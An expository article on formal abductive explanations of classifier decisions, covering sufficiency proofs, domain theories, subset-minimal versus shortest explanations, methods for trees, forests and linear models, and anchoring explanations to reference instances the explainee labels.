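# Minimality, size and convincingness in abductive explanations of classifier decisions

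## What is an abductive explanation of a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications to grant and loan applications to refuse. An abductive explanation of a decision is a set of facts about the case that provably guarantees the decision. Every possible case with the same facts gets the same decision, whatever its other features. These explanations come from formal explainable AI, which translates a trained model into logic and then derives statements about the model that are guaranteed to hold. Better-known tools such as LIME and Anchors offer no such guarantee because they probe a model with a sample of inputs.

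One decision usually has several abductive explanations, and sometimes a great many. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her loan can do little with a thousand of them, so a method has to choose. It can remove facts until the proof needs all those that remain, look for the shortest list of facts, or favor an explanation that also fits cases whose right answer the applicant already knows. The best choice depends partly on people, but the logic has to come first because it determines which explanations are available.

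### From attributes to conditions

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a case until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. A random forest is a collection of trees that vote on the class. Tests on numerical attributes compare them with thresholds. For example, one tree may test whether a salary S, in thousands, is over 30, and another whether it is over 20. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, treat each test as a Boolean condition, which is either true or false of a case. An instance, meaning one case given to the classifier, then becomes a row of ones and zeros, one for each condition. A binary classifier f maps each such row to one of two classes, 1 or 0.

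Explanations that use thresholds cover more cases than explanations that use exact values. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, give the example of a man of 1.82 m and 90 kg whom a system classes as at risk of a disease. An explanation that consists of those two figures applies only to people of exactly that height and weight, so it excludes a man of 1.81 m. An explanation that uses ranges, such as a height between 1.80 and 2.50 m and a weight between 90 and 150 kg, covers him. A condition such as "S over 30" is already a range.

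The drawback is that the conditions depend on one another. Anyone who earns over 30 also earns over 20, so a row in which "S over 30" is true and "S over 20" is false is impossible. Audemard and colleagues record such dependencies in a domain theory, a logical formula Σ that every instance must satisfy. Here Σ is "if S is over 30, then S is over 20". Such dependencies can rule out many rows. Ten thresholds on a single attribute yield 1,024 rows, but only 11 are possible, one for each interval that the thresholds mark off.

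### The definition

A literal is a condition or its negation, whichever is true of a given instance, such as "S over 30" for one applicant and "S not over 30" for another. The full description of an instance x, written lit(x), is the set of all literals true of x. A set of literals t covers x when every literal in t is true of x (t ⊆ lit(x)), and the coverage of t is the set of all instances it covers. With n independent conditions, a set of m literals covers 2^(n−m) instances, so each additional literal halves the coverage.

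An abductive explanation of the decision f(x) is a set of literals t that meets two requirements:

- Truth: t ⊆ lit(x).
- Sufficiency: f(x′) = f(x) for every feasible instance x′ with t ⊆ lit(x′).

"Feasible" means that x′ satisfies the domain theory. The definition does not require t to be short. The full description lit(x) always qualifies because only x fits it, so every decision has at least one abductive explanation, though not necessarily a helpful one. An explanation is subset-minimal if removing any literal would make it insufficient.

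To prove sufficiency, one looks for a counterexample, which is a feasible instance that t covers but f puts in the other class. If there is none, t is an explanation. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, note that this check is in general co-NP-complete, so every known method involves a search that can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. With only four conditions, one can do the check by hand.

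### A worked example

Audemard and colleagues use four independent conditions a, b, c and d, and the classifier

f = (a and not-b) or (not-c and not-d) or (a and not-c and d) or (not-b and c and d).

Since the conditions are independent, all 16 rows are possible. The function puts nine of them in class 1 and seven in class 0:

| Values of a, b | c, d = 0, 0 | c, d = 0, 1 | c, d = 1, 1 | c, d = 1, 0 |
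|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance to explain is x = (1, 0, 0, 0), which falls in class 1. Its description is {a, not-b, not-c, not-d}, and each of the 16 subsets of that description is a candidate explanation.

The empty set covers everything, including the seven instances in class 0, so it fails. No single literal is enough either. The instance (0, 0, 0, 1) is in class 0 and rules out both not-b and not-c; (1, 1, 1, 0) rules out a, and (0, 0, 1, 0) rules out not-d. That leaves the pairs, each of which covers four instances:

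| Pair | Instances covered | Counterexample in class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| {a, not-b} | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 | none |
| {a, not-c} | 1000, 1001, 1100, 1101 | none |
| {a, not-d} | 1000, 1010, 1100, 1110 | 1110 |
| {not-b, not-c} | 0000, 0001, 1000, 1001 | 0001 |
| {not-b, not-d} | 0000, 0010, 1000, 1010 | 0010 |
| {not-c, not-d} | 0000, 0100, 1000, 1100 | none |

The sufficient pairs are {not-c, not-d}, {a, not-b} and {a, not-c}. Each of the four triples contains at least one of these pairs, so it is also sufficient, as is the full description. The decision therefore has eight abductive explanations, and only the three pairs are subset-minimal.

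The pair {a, not-c} is an explanation even though it is not one of the formula's four parts. If a is true and c is false, then "not-c and not-d" applies when d is false, and "a and not-c and d" applies when d is true. Explanations therefore depend on the function, not on the formula used to express it.

The three pairs also have no literal in common. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a literal necessary when it occurs in every subset-minimal explanation, and they prove that changing exactly one necessary literal reverses the decision. No literal is necessary here, and x stays in class 1 if any single value is flipped. Reversing the decision requires flipping two values, for example a and c, which gives (0, 0, 1, 0). A minimal set of literals whose change can reverse the decision is a contrastive explanation. In *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations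 and Back Again*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) explain that a contrastive explanation answers "Why not the other class?", while an abductive explanation answers "Why this class?"

### What the domain theory changes

When a domain theory rules out some of the rows, there are fewer possible counterexamples, so an explanation may need fewer literals. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, show this with a function of two conditions, which the salary thresholds fit exactly. Let f give class 1 when "S over 30" and "S over 20" are both true or both false, that is, when S is above 30 or no higher than 20. Take an applicant with S = 35. Without the domain theory, the explanation needs both literals, because "S over 30" alone also covers the row where S is over 30 but not over 20, which f puts in class 0. No applicant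 can be in that row, so "S over 30" suffices once the domain theory is included.

An explanation of a positive decision must imply the formula Σ ⇒ f, so rows that Σ rules out as impossible count as positive cases. Gorji and Rubin find that counting them as negative cases instead, with the formula "Σ and f", yields the least concise reasons of all.

Dependencies can also add unnecessary explanations. Suppose that f gives class 1 exactly when S is not over 30, and an applicant has S = 15. "S not over 30" and "S not over 20" both explain the decision, and both are subset-minimal because each has only one literal. Cooper and Amgoud, whose own example has this structure, call an explanation like "S not over 20" superfluous. It is logically correct, but only because a salary not over 20 is also not over 30. They construct a case in which dependencies give a single decision exponentially many superfluous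 explanations. To avoid this, they discard any explanation whose coverage is strictly contained in that of another. This removes "S not over 20", because "S not over 30" covers the same applicants and more.

### One idea, several names

The terminology for abductive explanations is inconsistent. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) introduced the prime-implicant explanation, or PI-explanation. An implicant of a formula is a set of literals that guarantees the formula is true, and a prime implicant is one that no longer does so if any literal is removed. Darwiche and Hirth later renamed the PI-explanation a sufficient reason.

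The word "abductive" comes from *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018). Logical abduction is the search for hypotheses that are consistent with a background theory and, together with it, entail an observation. For a classifier, the theory is a logical encoding of the model, the observation is the decision, and the hypotheses are the literals of the instance. These literals are always consistent with the theory, since the instance makes them all true together, so only the entailment condition remains. The smallest sets of literals that satisfy it are again prime implicants.

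Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva distinguished explanations in general from subset-minimal ones, but later papers mostly defined an abductive explanation, or AXp, as subset-minimal. This left no name for sufficient sets that are not minimal. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages*, call any sufficient set a weak AXp, whether or not it is minimal, while Izza and colleagues use "weak" only for sets that are not minimal. Audemard and colleagues returned to the broad sense of "abductive explanation", which does not require minimality, and added the domain theory.

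| Name | Usage of | May contain redundant literals? | Domain theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-explanation | Shih and colleagues | no | no |
| Sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth | no | no |
| Sufficient reason | Gorji and Rubin | no | yes |
| AXp | Izza and colleagues | no | no |
| Weak AXp | Huang and colleagues | yes | no |
| Abductive explanation | Audemard and colleagues | yes | yes |

The broad sense is more useful when minimality itself is under discussion, because it lets us ask what purpose a redundant literal might serve.

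### What the guarantee covers

The proof behind an abductive explanation is about how the classifier behaves, not whether its decision is right. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college admissions classifier that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of four other attributes: an earlier application, a high grade average, work experience or a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has a high grade average and comes from a rich hometown, but she has no work experience and has not applied before. Her admission has two subset-minimal explanations. One is that she passed the exam and has a high grade average, and the other is that she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The proof is equally good for both. The explanation that cites her hometown correctly describes a biased classifier, which can treat two applicants differently when they differ only in where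 they come from.

An abductive explanation can likewise cover instances that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the explainee, the person who receives the explanation, knows for certain that (0, 0, 0, 0) belongs in class 0 (Audemard and colleagues call such a case a reference instance). In the worked example, f puts it in class 1. The pair {not-c, not-d} covers this instance and is still an abductive explanation for x, because sufficiency depends only on what f outputs.

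The guarantee also doesn't cover how the classifier works internally. "S not over 20" was sufficient in a case where the class depended only on whether S was over 30. The guarantee also depends on the domain theory being correct. Dependencies between thresholds are arithmetic, so they always hold. But Gorji and Rubin also consider rules such as "doctors never prescribe drug A and drug B together", and if a doctor does prescribe both, an explanation that relied on the rule may fail for that patient.

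### Fidelity, generalizability, persuasibility

*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) proposes three criteria for a good explanation. Fidelity is how faithful the explanation is to the system. Generalizability is how well the knowledge it conveys applies to further cases. Persuasibility is how useful it is to human users, which researchers gauge by users' understanding of it or satisfaction with it.

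Abductive explanations are as faithful as an explanation can be, at least in the sense that what they assert about f has no exceptions. Yang and colleagues write that no after-the-fact explanation of a single decision is fully faithful, which seems fair for the heuristic methods they survey but not for proofs. Yet an abductive explanation can fail a common fidelity test in their survey, which alters the features that the explanation names and checks whether the prediction changes. The pair {not-c, not-d} fails because flipping c and d in x gives (1, 0, 1, 1), which stays in class 1 since a and not-b still hold. The test checks for features that are necessary for the decision, while an abductive explanation consists of features that are together sufficient for it, and these need not be the same.

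For Yang and colleagues, generalizability is mostly predictive performance on test data, and they concede that little work applies it to explanations of single decisions. Audemard and colleagues define it more simply as the number of instances that an explanation covers. Removing redundant literals can raise this number but never lower it.

Persuasibility depends on who receives the explanation, unlike fidelity and coverage, which depend on the classifier, the possible instances and the explanation itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where an engineer may want a detailed explanation for safety, while a driver may want a brief one because there is no time to read more. They conclude that comparisons of persuasibility make sense only for the same users and the same task. They also warn that too much concern for user satisfaction could lead to explanations that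 persuade people instead of interpreting the system. Persuasibility, as they use the term, includes convincingness, the degree to which the explainee regards the explanation as a good reason for the decision.

In the worked example, only convincingness can distinguish the three subset-minimal explanations of x, because each has a proof, contains two literals and covers four of the 16 instances. If one is better than the others, it is because of knowledge that the explainee has and that is not part of the classifier.

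## What is the difference between a minimal explanation and a shortest one?

In a subset-minimal explanation, every literal is necessary for the proof. A minimum-size explanation has the fewest literals possible for the instance. Every minimum-size explanation is also subset-minimal, because deleting a redundant literal would produce a shorter one, but a subset-minimal explanation need not be minimum-size. The three pairs in the worked example were equally long, but one decision can have subset-minimal explanations of very different lengths, and the usual way of finding one gives little control over its length.

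### Deleting literals one at a time

The usual method is greedy deletion. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, set it out for boosted trees, which are collections of trees whose numerical outputs add up to a score. It works for any classifier that has a sufficiency check:

1. Start with the full description of the instance, t = lit(x).
2. Go through the literals in some order. For each one, check whether t would still be sufficient without it.
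3. If so, delete the literal. If not, keep it.
4. After the last literal, return t.

With n literals, this takes n checks. One pass is enough for a subset-minimal result, because a literal that was necessary when the algorithm checked it stays necessary after later deletions. The algorithm keeps a literal only if t without it covers a counterexample. Later deletions remove literals from t, and a smaller set of literals covers every instance that the larger set did, so the final set without that literal still covers the same counterexample.

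The function f = a or (b and c) puts the instance x = (1, 1, 1) in class 1. If the algorithm tries to delete the features in the order a, b, c, it deletes a, because {b, c} is sufficient. It keeps b, because {c} covers (0, 0, 1), which is in class 0, and it keeps c, because {b} covers (0, 1, 0), which is also in class 0. The result is {b, c}. In the order b, c, a, it deletes b and then c, because a alone guarantees class 1, and it keeps a, because the empty set covers every instance. The result is {a}. Both results are subset-minimal, but only {a} is minimum-size. {a} also covers four of the eight instances, while {b, c} covers two. The algorithm returns {b, c} for the two orders that start with a, and {a} for the other four.

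Greedy deletion can return any subset-minimal explanation if it tries to delete that explanation's literals last. Some order therefore always leads to a minimum-size explanation, but choosing that order requires already knowing the explanation.

A bad order can produce a much longer explanation than necessary. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, describe a family of decision trees that give class 1 when the first n conditions are all true or the last p conditions are all true. An instance in which every condition is true has exactly two subset-minimal explanations, one with n literals and one with p. The function above is the case n = 1, p = 2. With n = 1 and p = 100, an algorithm that tries to drop the first condition first returns 100 literals, although one would be enough.

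Arenas and colleagues consider a logical language that can compare explanations only by whether one is contained in another. This language can define subset-minimal explanations, but they use this family to prove that it cannot define minimum-size ones, even for decision trees, because minimum size requires counting. In practice, one can confirm that an explanation is subset-minimal by trying to delete each of its literals, but confirming that it is minimum-size requires ruling out every smaller set of literals in the description, including sets that share no literals with it.

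### The cost for decision trees

The difference in difficulty between finding a minimal explanation and finding a shortest one depends on the classifier. For a decision tree, one can easily check whether a set of literals is sufficient by following every branch they leave open and seeing whether all the leaves reached give the same class. Greedy deletion therefore finds a minimal explanation in polynomial time. Bounia, Goliot and Chafik note in *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees* that finding a minimum-size explanation of the same decision is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. They add that one instance can have exponentially many minimum-size explanations, so requiring minimum size may still leave many to choose from.

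An explanation of a decision tree's classification must rule out every path that leads to a leaf of the other class. A literal rules out a path if it contradicts one of the tests along it. For example, a tree for f = a or (b and c) can test a first, then b if a is false, then c if b is true. Two paths lead to class 0: "a false, b false" and "a false, b true, c false". For x = (1, 1, 1), either a or b rules out the first path, and either a or c rules out the second. The only minimal explanations, meaning those without a redundant literal, are therefore {a} and {b, c}, and {a} is the shortest.

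With hundreds of paths, finding the smallest selection is a difficult combinatorial problem. Bounia and colleagues use a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies all hard requirements and as many soft ones as possible. Here the hard requirements are to block every path, and the soft ones are to leave out each literal. Arenas and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary logic solver is enough to find a minimum-size explanation if the sufficiency check runs in polynomial time. A call can still be slow, but modern solvers handle many such problems well.

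### Linear models and the option to abstain

For linear models, finding a shortest explanation takes almost no extra computation compared with finding a minimal one. A linear model computes a score s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and decides by comparing it with a threshold. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) study linear models with a reject option. Such a model gives the positive class if the score is above a threshold t₊, the negative class if it is below a lower threshold t₋, and otherwise rejects the case, for example so that a person can decide. Their method, MINABRO, finds minimum-size explanations of all three outcomes. Each explanation is a set of features with their exact values, and each feature has a known range.

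A set of features is sufficient for a positive decision if the score still reaches t₊ when those features keep their observed values and every other feature takes the value in its range that lowers the score most. Adding feature j to the set raises this worst-case score by δⱼ, whatever else is in the set. MINABRO therefore sorts the features by δⱼ and adds them from largest to smallest until the worst-case score reaches t₊. At each step, no other set of the same size has a higher worst-case score, so no set smaller than the final one is sufficient. Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows as n log n. Negative decisions work the same way in reverse.

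The function a or (b and c) is a linear classifier, since it equals 1 exactly when 2a + b + c ≥ 2. For x = (1, 1, 1), the lowest possible score is 0 when no features are fixed, and fixing a, b or c raises it by 2, 1 or 1. Sorting the features by these increases puts a first, and fixing a alone reaches the threshold. Sorting therefore avoids the longer explanation {b, c}, which greedy deletion can return if it drops a first.

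Rejected cases are harder to explain because the score must stay above t₋ and below t₊ at the same time. Holding one feature may help a lot with the upper limit and hardly at all with the lower one, so there is no single ranking to follow. Fernandes and Rocha introduce a variable zⱼ, which is 1 if feature j is in the explanation and 0 if it isn't, and have a solver

minimize z₁ + … + zₙ, subject to M − Σ pⱼzⱼ ≤ t₊ and m + Σ qⱼzⱼ ≥ t₋.

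Here M and m are the highest and lowest scores possible with no feature held. Holding feature j lowers M by pⱼ and raises m by qⱼ. This is a 0–1 integer linear program, which is NP-hard to solve in general.

They tested MINABRO on logistic regression models for ten public datasets with between 4 and 784 features. One rival was AbLinRO, an earlier method that guarantees sufficiency but not minimum size. The other was Anchors, which relies on samples and here needed a rule to hold in only 95% of cases. The average numbers of features for six of the datasets, with classified cases before the slash and rejected cases after it, were:

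| Dataset (features) | MINABRO | AbLinRO | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart Disease (13) | 7.15 / 6.84 | 7.44 / 6.61 | 2.63 / 2.79 |
| Credit Card (29) | 15.76 / 17.33 | 20.33 / 20.44 | 0.19 / 7.56 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 1.69 / 2.00 | 1.69 / 2.00 | 2.05 / 2.00 |
| Spambase (57) | 28.20 / 44.03 | 30.19 / 48.89 | 1.24 / 2.17 |
| Sonar (60) | 42.33 / 39.33 | 52.44 / 48.80 | 2.72 / 2.04 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 (784) | 253.2 / 533.0 | 361.3 / 573.3 | 0.16 / 0.00 |

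Compared with AbLinRO's explanations, minimum-size explanations were no shorter on Breast Cancer and 30% shorter on the classified MNIST images, which show handwritten digits. But even the shortest proof can be too long for anyone to take in, as when it lists 253 pixels. On Sonar, guaranteeing a decision takes an average of 42 of the 60 features. Anchors gave much shorter explanations because it didn't have to prove them, but most of its explanations on MNIST were empty, so they gave no reason for the decision.

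The table's row for rejected Heart Disease cases can't be right as it stands. AbLinRO's average of 6.61 features is lower than MINABRO's 6.84, which is impossible if MINABRO's explanations are minimum-size and both methods explained the same cases under the same thresholds. The figures for rejected MNIST images come from only three images, since the model rejected 7.32% of 41.

MINABRO was also much faster. On the nine datasets other than MNIST, it took less than 6 milliseconds per explanation on average, while AbLinRO took between 0.17 and 4.6 seconds and Anchors between 0.06 and 67 seconds. On MNIST, it took 23 milliseconds for classified images and 167 for rejected ones, while AbLinRO took more than a minute and Anchors more than four minutes. MINABRO was faster than AbLinRO despite solving a nominally harder problem because it calls a solver only once for a rejected case and never for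 a classified one, while AbLinRO calls a solver once per feature.

### Short explanations for random forests

In a random forest the trees vote, and a set of literals can guarantee the result without guaranteeing that any particular majority of trees votes for it. One therefore can't check sufficiency tree by tree, so even greedy deletion needs a solver at each step. It is still practical for forests of moderate size. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, used 20 datasets and forests of 100 trees, each at most six tests deep. PyXAI, an existing tool built on logic solvers, found a subset-minimal explanation within 100 seconds for every instance. Their own method, which uses a form of logic programming, did so for 57.7% of instances.

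Minimum-size explanations of forests are much harder to find. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) reports that they take too much computation and proposes a substitute, the majoritary reason. This is a set of literals that guarantees the decided class in each of more than half of the trees, and no longer does so if any literal is removed. Checking each tree separately is fast. Every majoritary reason is an abductive explanation, since the trees it fixes are enough to win the vote.

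A majoritary reason may contain literals that are redundant for the forest as a whole. Suppose that a forest has three trees. The first votes for class 1 when a is true, the second when b is true, and the third when b is false. Exactly one of the last two trees votes for class 1 for any instance, so the forest's decision depends only on a. For an instance in which a and b are both true, {a} is a sufficient explanation. But {a} guarantees the vote of only one tree, not a majority, so the only majoritary reason is {a, b}.

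The shortest majoritary reason can never be shorter than the shortest explanation overall. But in the experiments of *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, majoritary reasons were generally smaller than the forest's subset-minimal explanations, and easier to compute. This is because greedy deletion can end on a long subset-minimal explanation, and the shortest one is too hard to compute. A MaxSAT solver found the shortest explanations in the experiments by searching for small majoritary reasons, and it could return its best result so far whenever it was stopped. A slightly stricter requirement that is easy to check can therefore yield shorter explanations in practice than the exact requirement.

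Finding one majoritary reason is easy, but listing them all rarely is. Within 100 seconds, PyXAI listed every majoritary reason for 0.4% of Takemura and colleagues' instances, and their own method did so for 6.4%.

### What counts as length

For the Adult dataset of census records, decisions for which that list was complete had an average of 72,112 majoritary reasons each, with an average length of 77 literals, even though Adult has only 14 attributes. Chagas and colleagues, who explained boosted trees trained on the same dataset, report average lengths between 4.9 and 7.4. The two studies explain different models and also measure length in different units. Takemura and colleagues count conditions, such as "age over 30" and "age over 35", while Chagas and colleagues count attributes, such as age.

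Which explanation is shortest can depend on whether we count conditions or attributes. Suppose one explanation says that an applicant's salary is between 20 and 30 and her age between 40 and 50, and another says that she owns her home, has a job and has no debts. The first has four conditions on two attributes, and the second has three conditions on three attributes. The first is therefore shorter if we count attributes, and the second is shorter if we count conditions.

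Chagas and colleagues' explanations also state exact values, so they cover fewer cases than their length suggests.

A shorter explanation always covers more instances if the conditions are independent. When conditions depend on each other, two explanations of equal length can differ in coverage, as "salary not over 30" and the superfluous "salary not over 20" did. Cooper and Amgoud's coverage-based definition keeps only the first.

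The shortest explanation is sometimes also the one with the greatest coverage. This happens in an example constructed to show how many superfluous explanations there can be. The class depends on a single condition, which is true exactly when about half or more of the others are. With 21 conditions, all true, the decision has 184,756 subset-minimal explanations of ten literals each, plus one that consists of the decisive condition alone.

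Subset-minimality is still needed when explanations are compared by coverage. Suppose that only women can be pregnant and that the class depends only on pregnancy. Then {pregnant} and {pregnant, woman} cover exactly the same people, so comparing their coverage would not remove the redundant literal. Greedy deletion would remove it, but on its own it can end on a superfluous explanation. Starting from "salary not over 20" and "salary not over 30", it may delete the second, even when the class depends only on whether the salary is over 30. To avoid this, a method must compare the coverage of different explanations, which Cooper and Amgoud show makes the computation much harder.

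### Longer explanations that guarantee more

A redundant literal can still be useful, because it is redundant only relative to what the explanation has to guarantee. An ordinary abductive explanation guarantees the class but not the model's confidence. Chagas and colleagues give an example in which the same explanation covers two flowers, although the model is 98% confident that one is an iris of the species *setosa* and only 51% confident about the other.

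The minimum confidence threshold of an explanation is the score closest to the decision boundary among the instances the explanation covers. An ordinary explanation only has to keep that score on the right side of the boundary, while a confidence-aware explanation has to keep it at or beyond a value τ that the user chooses, which can't exceed the confidence of the instance itself. Greedy deletion still works if it calculates the worst-case score instead of checking sufficiency, because adding literals can never make the worst case worse.

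In their experiments they explained 100 instances of each class from four datasets and set τ to 25%, 50% or 75% of the instance's own score. For the positive class, the average number of attributes was as follows, with the average guaranteed confidence in brackets:

| Dataset (attributes) | Class only | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 3.52 (0.59) | 4.03 (0.70) | 4.38 (0.77) | 5.29 (0.81) |
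| Adult (14) | 4.86 (0.58) | 5.06 (0.71) | 5.60 (0.79) | 6.69 (0.84) |
| Mushroom (22) | 3.30 (0.62) | 4.65 (0.91) | 6.03 (0.97) | 8.03 (0.99) |
| Spambase (57) | 13.25 (0.52) | 15.15 (0.71) | 17.45 (0.83) | 19.12 (0.89) |

The first column shows how weak the ordinary guarantee is. On Spambase the model's average confidence on the instances was 92%, but their explanations guaranteed only 52% confidence. The strictest threshold makes explanations 38% longer on Adult and more than doubles their length on Mushroom. Chagas and colleagues call the added length modest, which is fair relative to the total number of attributes, but a reader is more likely to compare it with the original explanation. The 25% threshold looks like a better trade-off, since on Adult it raises the guarantee from 58% to 71% with an average of 0.2 extra attributes.

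Chagas and colleagues found an explanation of the same length with a stronger guarantee for between 1% and 34% of instances, depending on the dataset and class. The better explanation may not contain the original one, so they compute a new explanation instead of adding literals to the original. For one person in Adult, the original explanation had five attributes and guaranteed a confidence of 0.51. The new one had six and guaranteed 0.89, but it left out age and occupation and added marital status, working hours and capital losses.

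### Letting the user weight the literals

A short explanation can also be useless to the person who receives it. Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*, give the example of a patient with blurred vision whose doctor suspects Marfan syndrome. The explanation "Marfan syndrome" is only two words long, but the patient has never heard of it. He learns more from being told what it implies in terms he knows, that he has a hereditary disease and that it isn't myopia.

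One way to take the explainee into account is to give each condition a weight. Bounia and colleagues illustrate this with a bank's decision tree that refuses a loan to an applicant who has no permanent contract, is over 50, earns less than 35,000 and has not repaid an earlier loan. The refusal has three subset-minimal explanations. Each includes the unpaid loan and two of the other three facts, so all of them are minimum-size and can't be ranked by length. The banker would rather not cite age, because the applicant can't change it. With weights of 5 for the contract, 1 for age, 8 for income and 4 for the unpaid loan, the explanation that leaves out age scores 17, and the others score 13 and 10. Solving a weighted version of the MaxSAT problem finds the explanation with the highest total.

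Maximizing the total weight can favor longer explanations, because every extra literal adds to the total. The loan example doesn't show this because its three explanations are equally long. For the function a or (b and c) with equal weights, the method would choose {b, c} over {a}, even though {a} is shorter. An earlier method, which Bounia and colleagues contrast with their own, minimizes the sum of the weights, so equal weights give a minimum-size explanation. A banker using that method would give age a high weight to discourage its use.

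Either way, someone has to supply the weights. Bounia and colleagues had no real users to ask, so they took weights from formulas, such as the frequency of words in ordinary language and standard scores of how much each feature matters to the model.

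## What does it mean to anchor an explanation to reference instances, and what does it cost in length?

Many people can name cases whose right answer they know, though few could say how much weight each condition deserves. A loan officer, for example, remembers applicants who should have received a loan and others who should not have. Audemard and colleagues use such cases to choose among abductive explanations. They look for an explanation that also fits cases the explainee would decide the same way, and they reject any that fits a case she would decide differently.

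### Reference instances and anchoring levels

A reference instance is an instance whose correct class the explainee is sure of. She supplies the instances and labels each with that class. Her label can differ from the classifier's output, since classifiers make mistakes, and from the label in the training data, which she may never have seen. Audemard and colleagues also call these instances "anchors", but these anchors are unrelated to the sampling tool called Anchors.

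For a given decision, a reference is supporting if its label is the decided class and opposing if its label is the other class. An abductive explanation t of f(x) is k-anchored if it meets two further requirements:

- Support: t covers at least k supporting references.
- No opposition: t covers no opposing reference.

The number k is the anchoring level. An explanation is most anchored if it is k-anchored and no explanation of the same instance is (k+1)-anchored. Every 2-anchored explanation is also 1-anchored and 0-anchored, so raising k can remove explanations from the choice but never add any. Even level 0 rules out some explanations, because the second requirement still applies.

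The requirement on opposing references is the stricter of the two, because covering a single one disqualifies an explanation, however many supporting references it also covers. This is reasonable if the explainee is certain of her labels, since she could object that the same reason would also justify a decision she knows to be wrong. But one mistaken label can eliminate an otherwise good explanation.

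### Anchoring the worked example

In the worked example, the instance x = 1000 had eight abductive explanations for class 1, three of them subset-minimal. Audemard and colleagues add four references labelled 1, namely 0011, 1010, 1100 and 1101, and three labelled 0, namely 0000, 0010 and 0110. The eight explanations then differ:

| Explanation | Supporting references covered | Opposing references covered | Highest anchoring level |
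|---|---|---|---|
| {a, not-c} | 1100, 1101 | none | 2 |
| {a, not-b} | 1010 | none | 1 |
| {not-c, not-d} | 1100 | 0000 | not anchored |
| {a, not-b, not-d} | 1010 | none | 1 |
| {a, not-c, not-d} | 1100 | none | 1 |
| {a, not-b, not-c} | none | none | 0 |
| {not-b, not-c, not-d} | none | 0000 | not anchored |
| {a, not-b, not-c, not-d} | none | none | 0 |

The only most anchored explanation is {a, not-c}. No explanation reaches level 3. The reference 0011 shares only not-b with x, and not-b alone is not sufficient, so no explanation can cover 0011. An explanation covering the other three supporting references could contain only the literal a, which is not sufficient either.

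Of the three opposing references, only 0000 makes a difference, because the classifier wrongly puts it in class 1. The classifier correctly puts 0010 and 0110 in class 0, and an abductive explanation for class 1 never covers an instance that the classifier puts in class 0.

If the classifier assigned a supporting reference labelled 1 to class 0, no explanation for class 1 could cover it. The explainee would lose a possible supporting case, but no explanation would be disqualified.

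### Why anchoring is usually compatible with minimality

Requiring an explanation to cover familiar cases gives no reason to add literals to it. Removing a literal never narrows coverage, so the shorter explanation keeps every supporting reference and may gain some.

Now suppose that the classifier agrees with the label of every reference. In that case some most anchored explanation is subset-minimal. The proof has three steps:

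1. An abductive explanation covers only instances that the classifier puts in the decided class. Since the labels agree with the classifier, it covers no opposing reference. The second requirement therefore holds for every abductive explanation.
2. Take a most anchored explanation t that covers k supporting references. Delete redundant literals until none is left, and call the result t′. By construction, t′ is a subset-minimal abductive explanation.
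3. Every reference that t covers, t′ covers too, so t′ covers at least k supporting references. It can't cover more, because k was the highest level possible. So t′ is also most anchored.

The proof shows that at least one most anchored explanation is minimal, but others may not be. If 1100 were the only reference in the worked example, {a, not-c}, {not-c, not-d} and {a, not-c, not-d} would all be most anchored at level 1, although the last contains a redundant literal. That literal does not improve the anchoring, so a method can delete it.

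When conditions depend on one another, one explanation can cover everything that another covers without being a subset of it. For example, "salary not over 30" covers every instance that "salary not over 20" covers. The proof extends to such pairs. If the classifier agrees with all the labels, replacing an explanation with one that covers the same instances and more keeps every supporting reference. At least one of the most anchored explanations therefore has no redundant literals and is not superfluous.

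The coverage of two explanations has to be compared over all feasible instances. Cooper and Amgoud show that one set of literals can cover everything another does on a small list of instances but not on a larger one. So if one explanation covers every reference instance that a second covers, it may still miss many other instances that the second covers.

### When the classifier contradicts a label

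The first step of the proof fails if the classifier puts an opposing reference in the decided class, because an abductive explanation may then cover that reference. Disagreement between the classifier and a reference doesn't always cause a conflict with minimality. For example, the classifier is wrong about 0000, but {a, not-c} is still both most anchored and subset-minimal. A conflict arises only if every subset-minimal explanation that would otherwise be best covers a contradicted reference.

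Audemard and colleagues give an example in which anchoring lengthens the explanation. They add 1001 to the references labelled 0, although the classifier puts it in class 1. Both {a, not-b} and {a, not-c} cover 1001, so neither is anchored at any level, and 0000 already disqualifies {not-c, not-d}. The best explanations are now {a, not-b, not-d} and {a, not-c, not-d}, which are 1-anchored. Neither is subset-minimal as a plain abductive explanation, because sufficiency doesn't require not-d, which is included only to exclude 1001, where d is true.

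Both are still minimal in another sense, because removing any literal would make the explanation either insufficient or open to an opposing reference. Audemard and colleagues call such an explanation a subset-minimal anchored explanation, so "subset-minimal" means something different here than it does for plain explanations.

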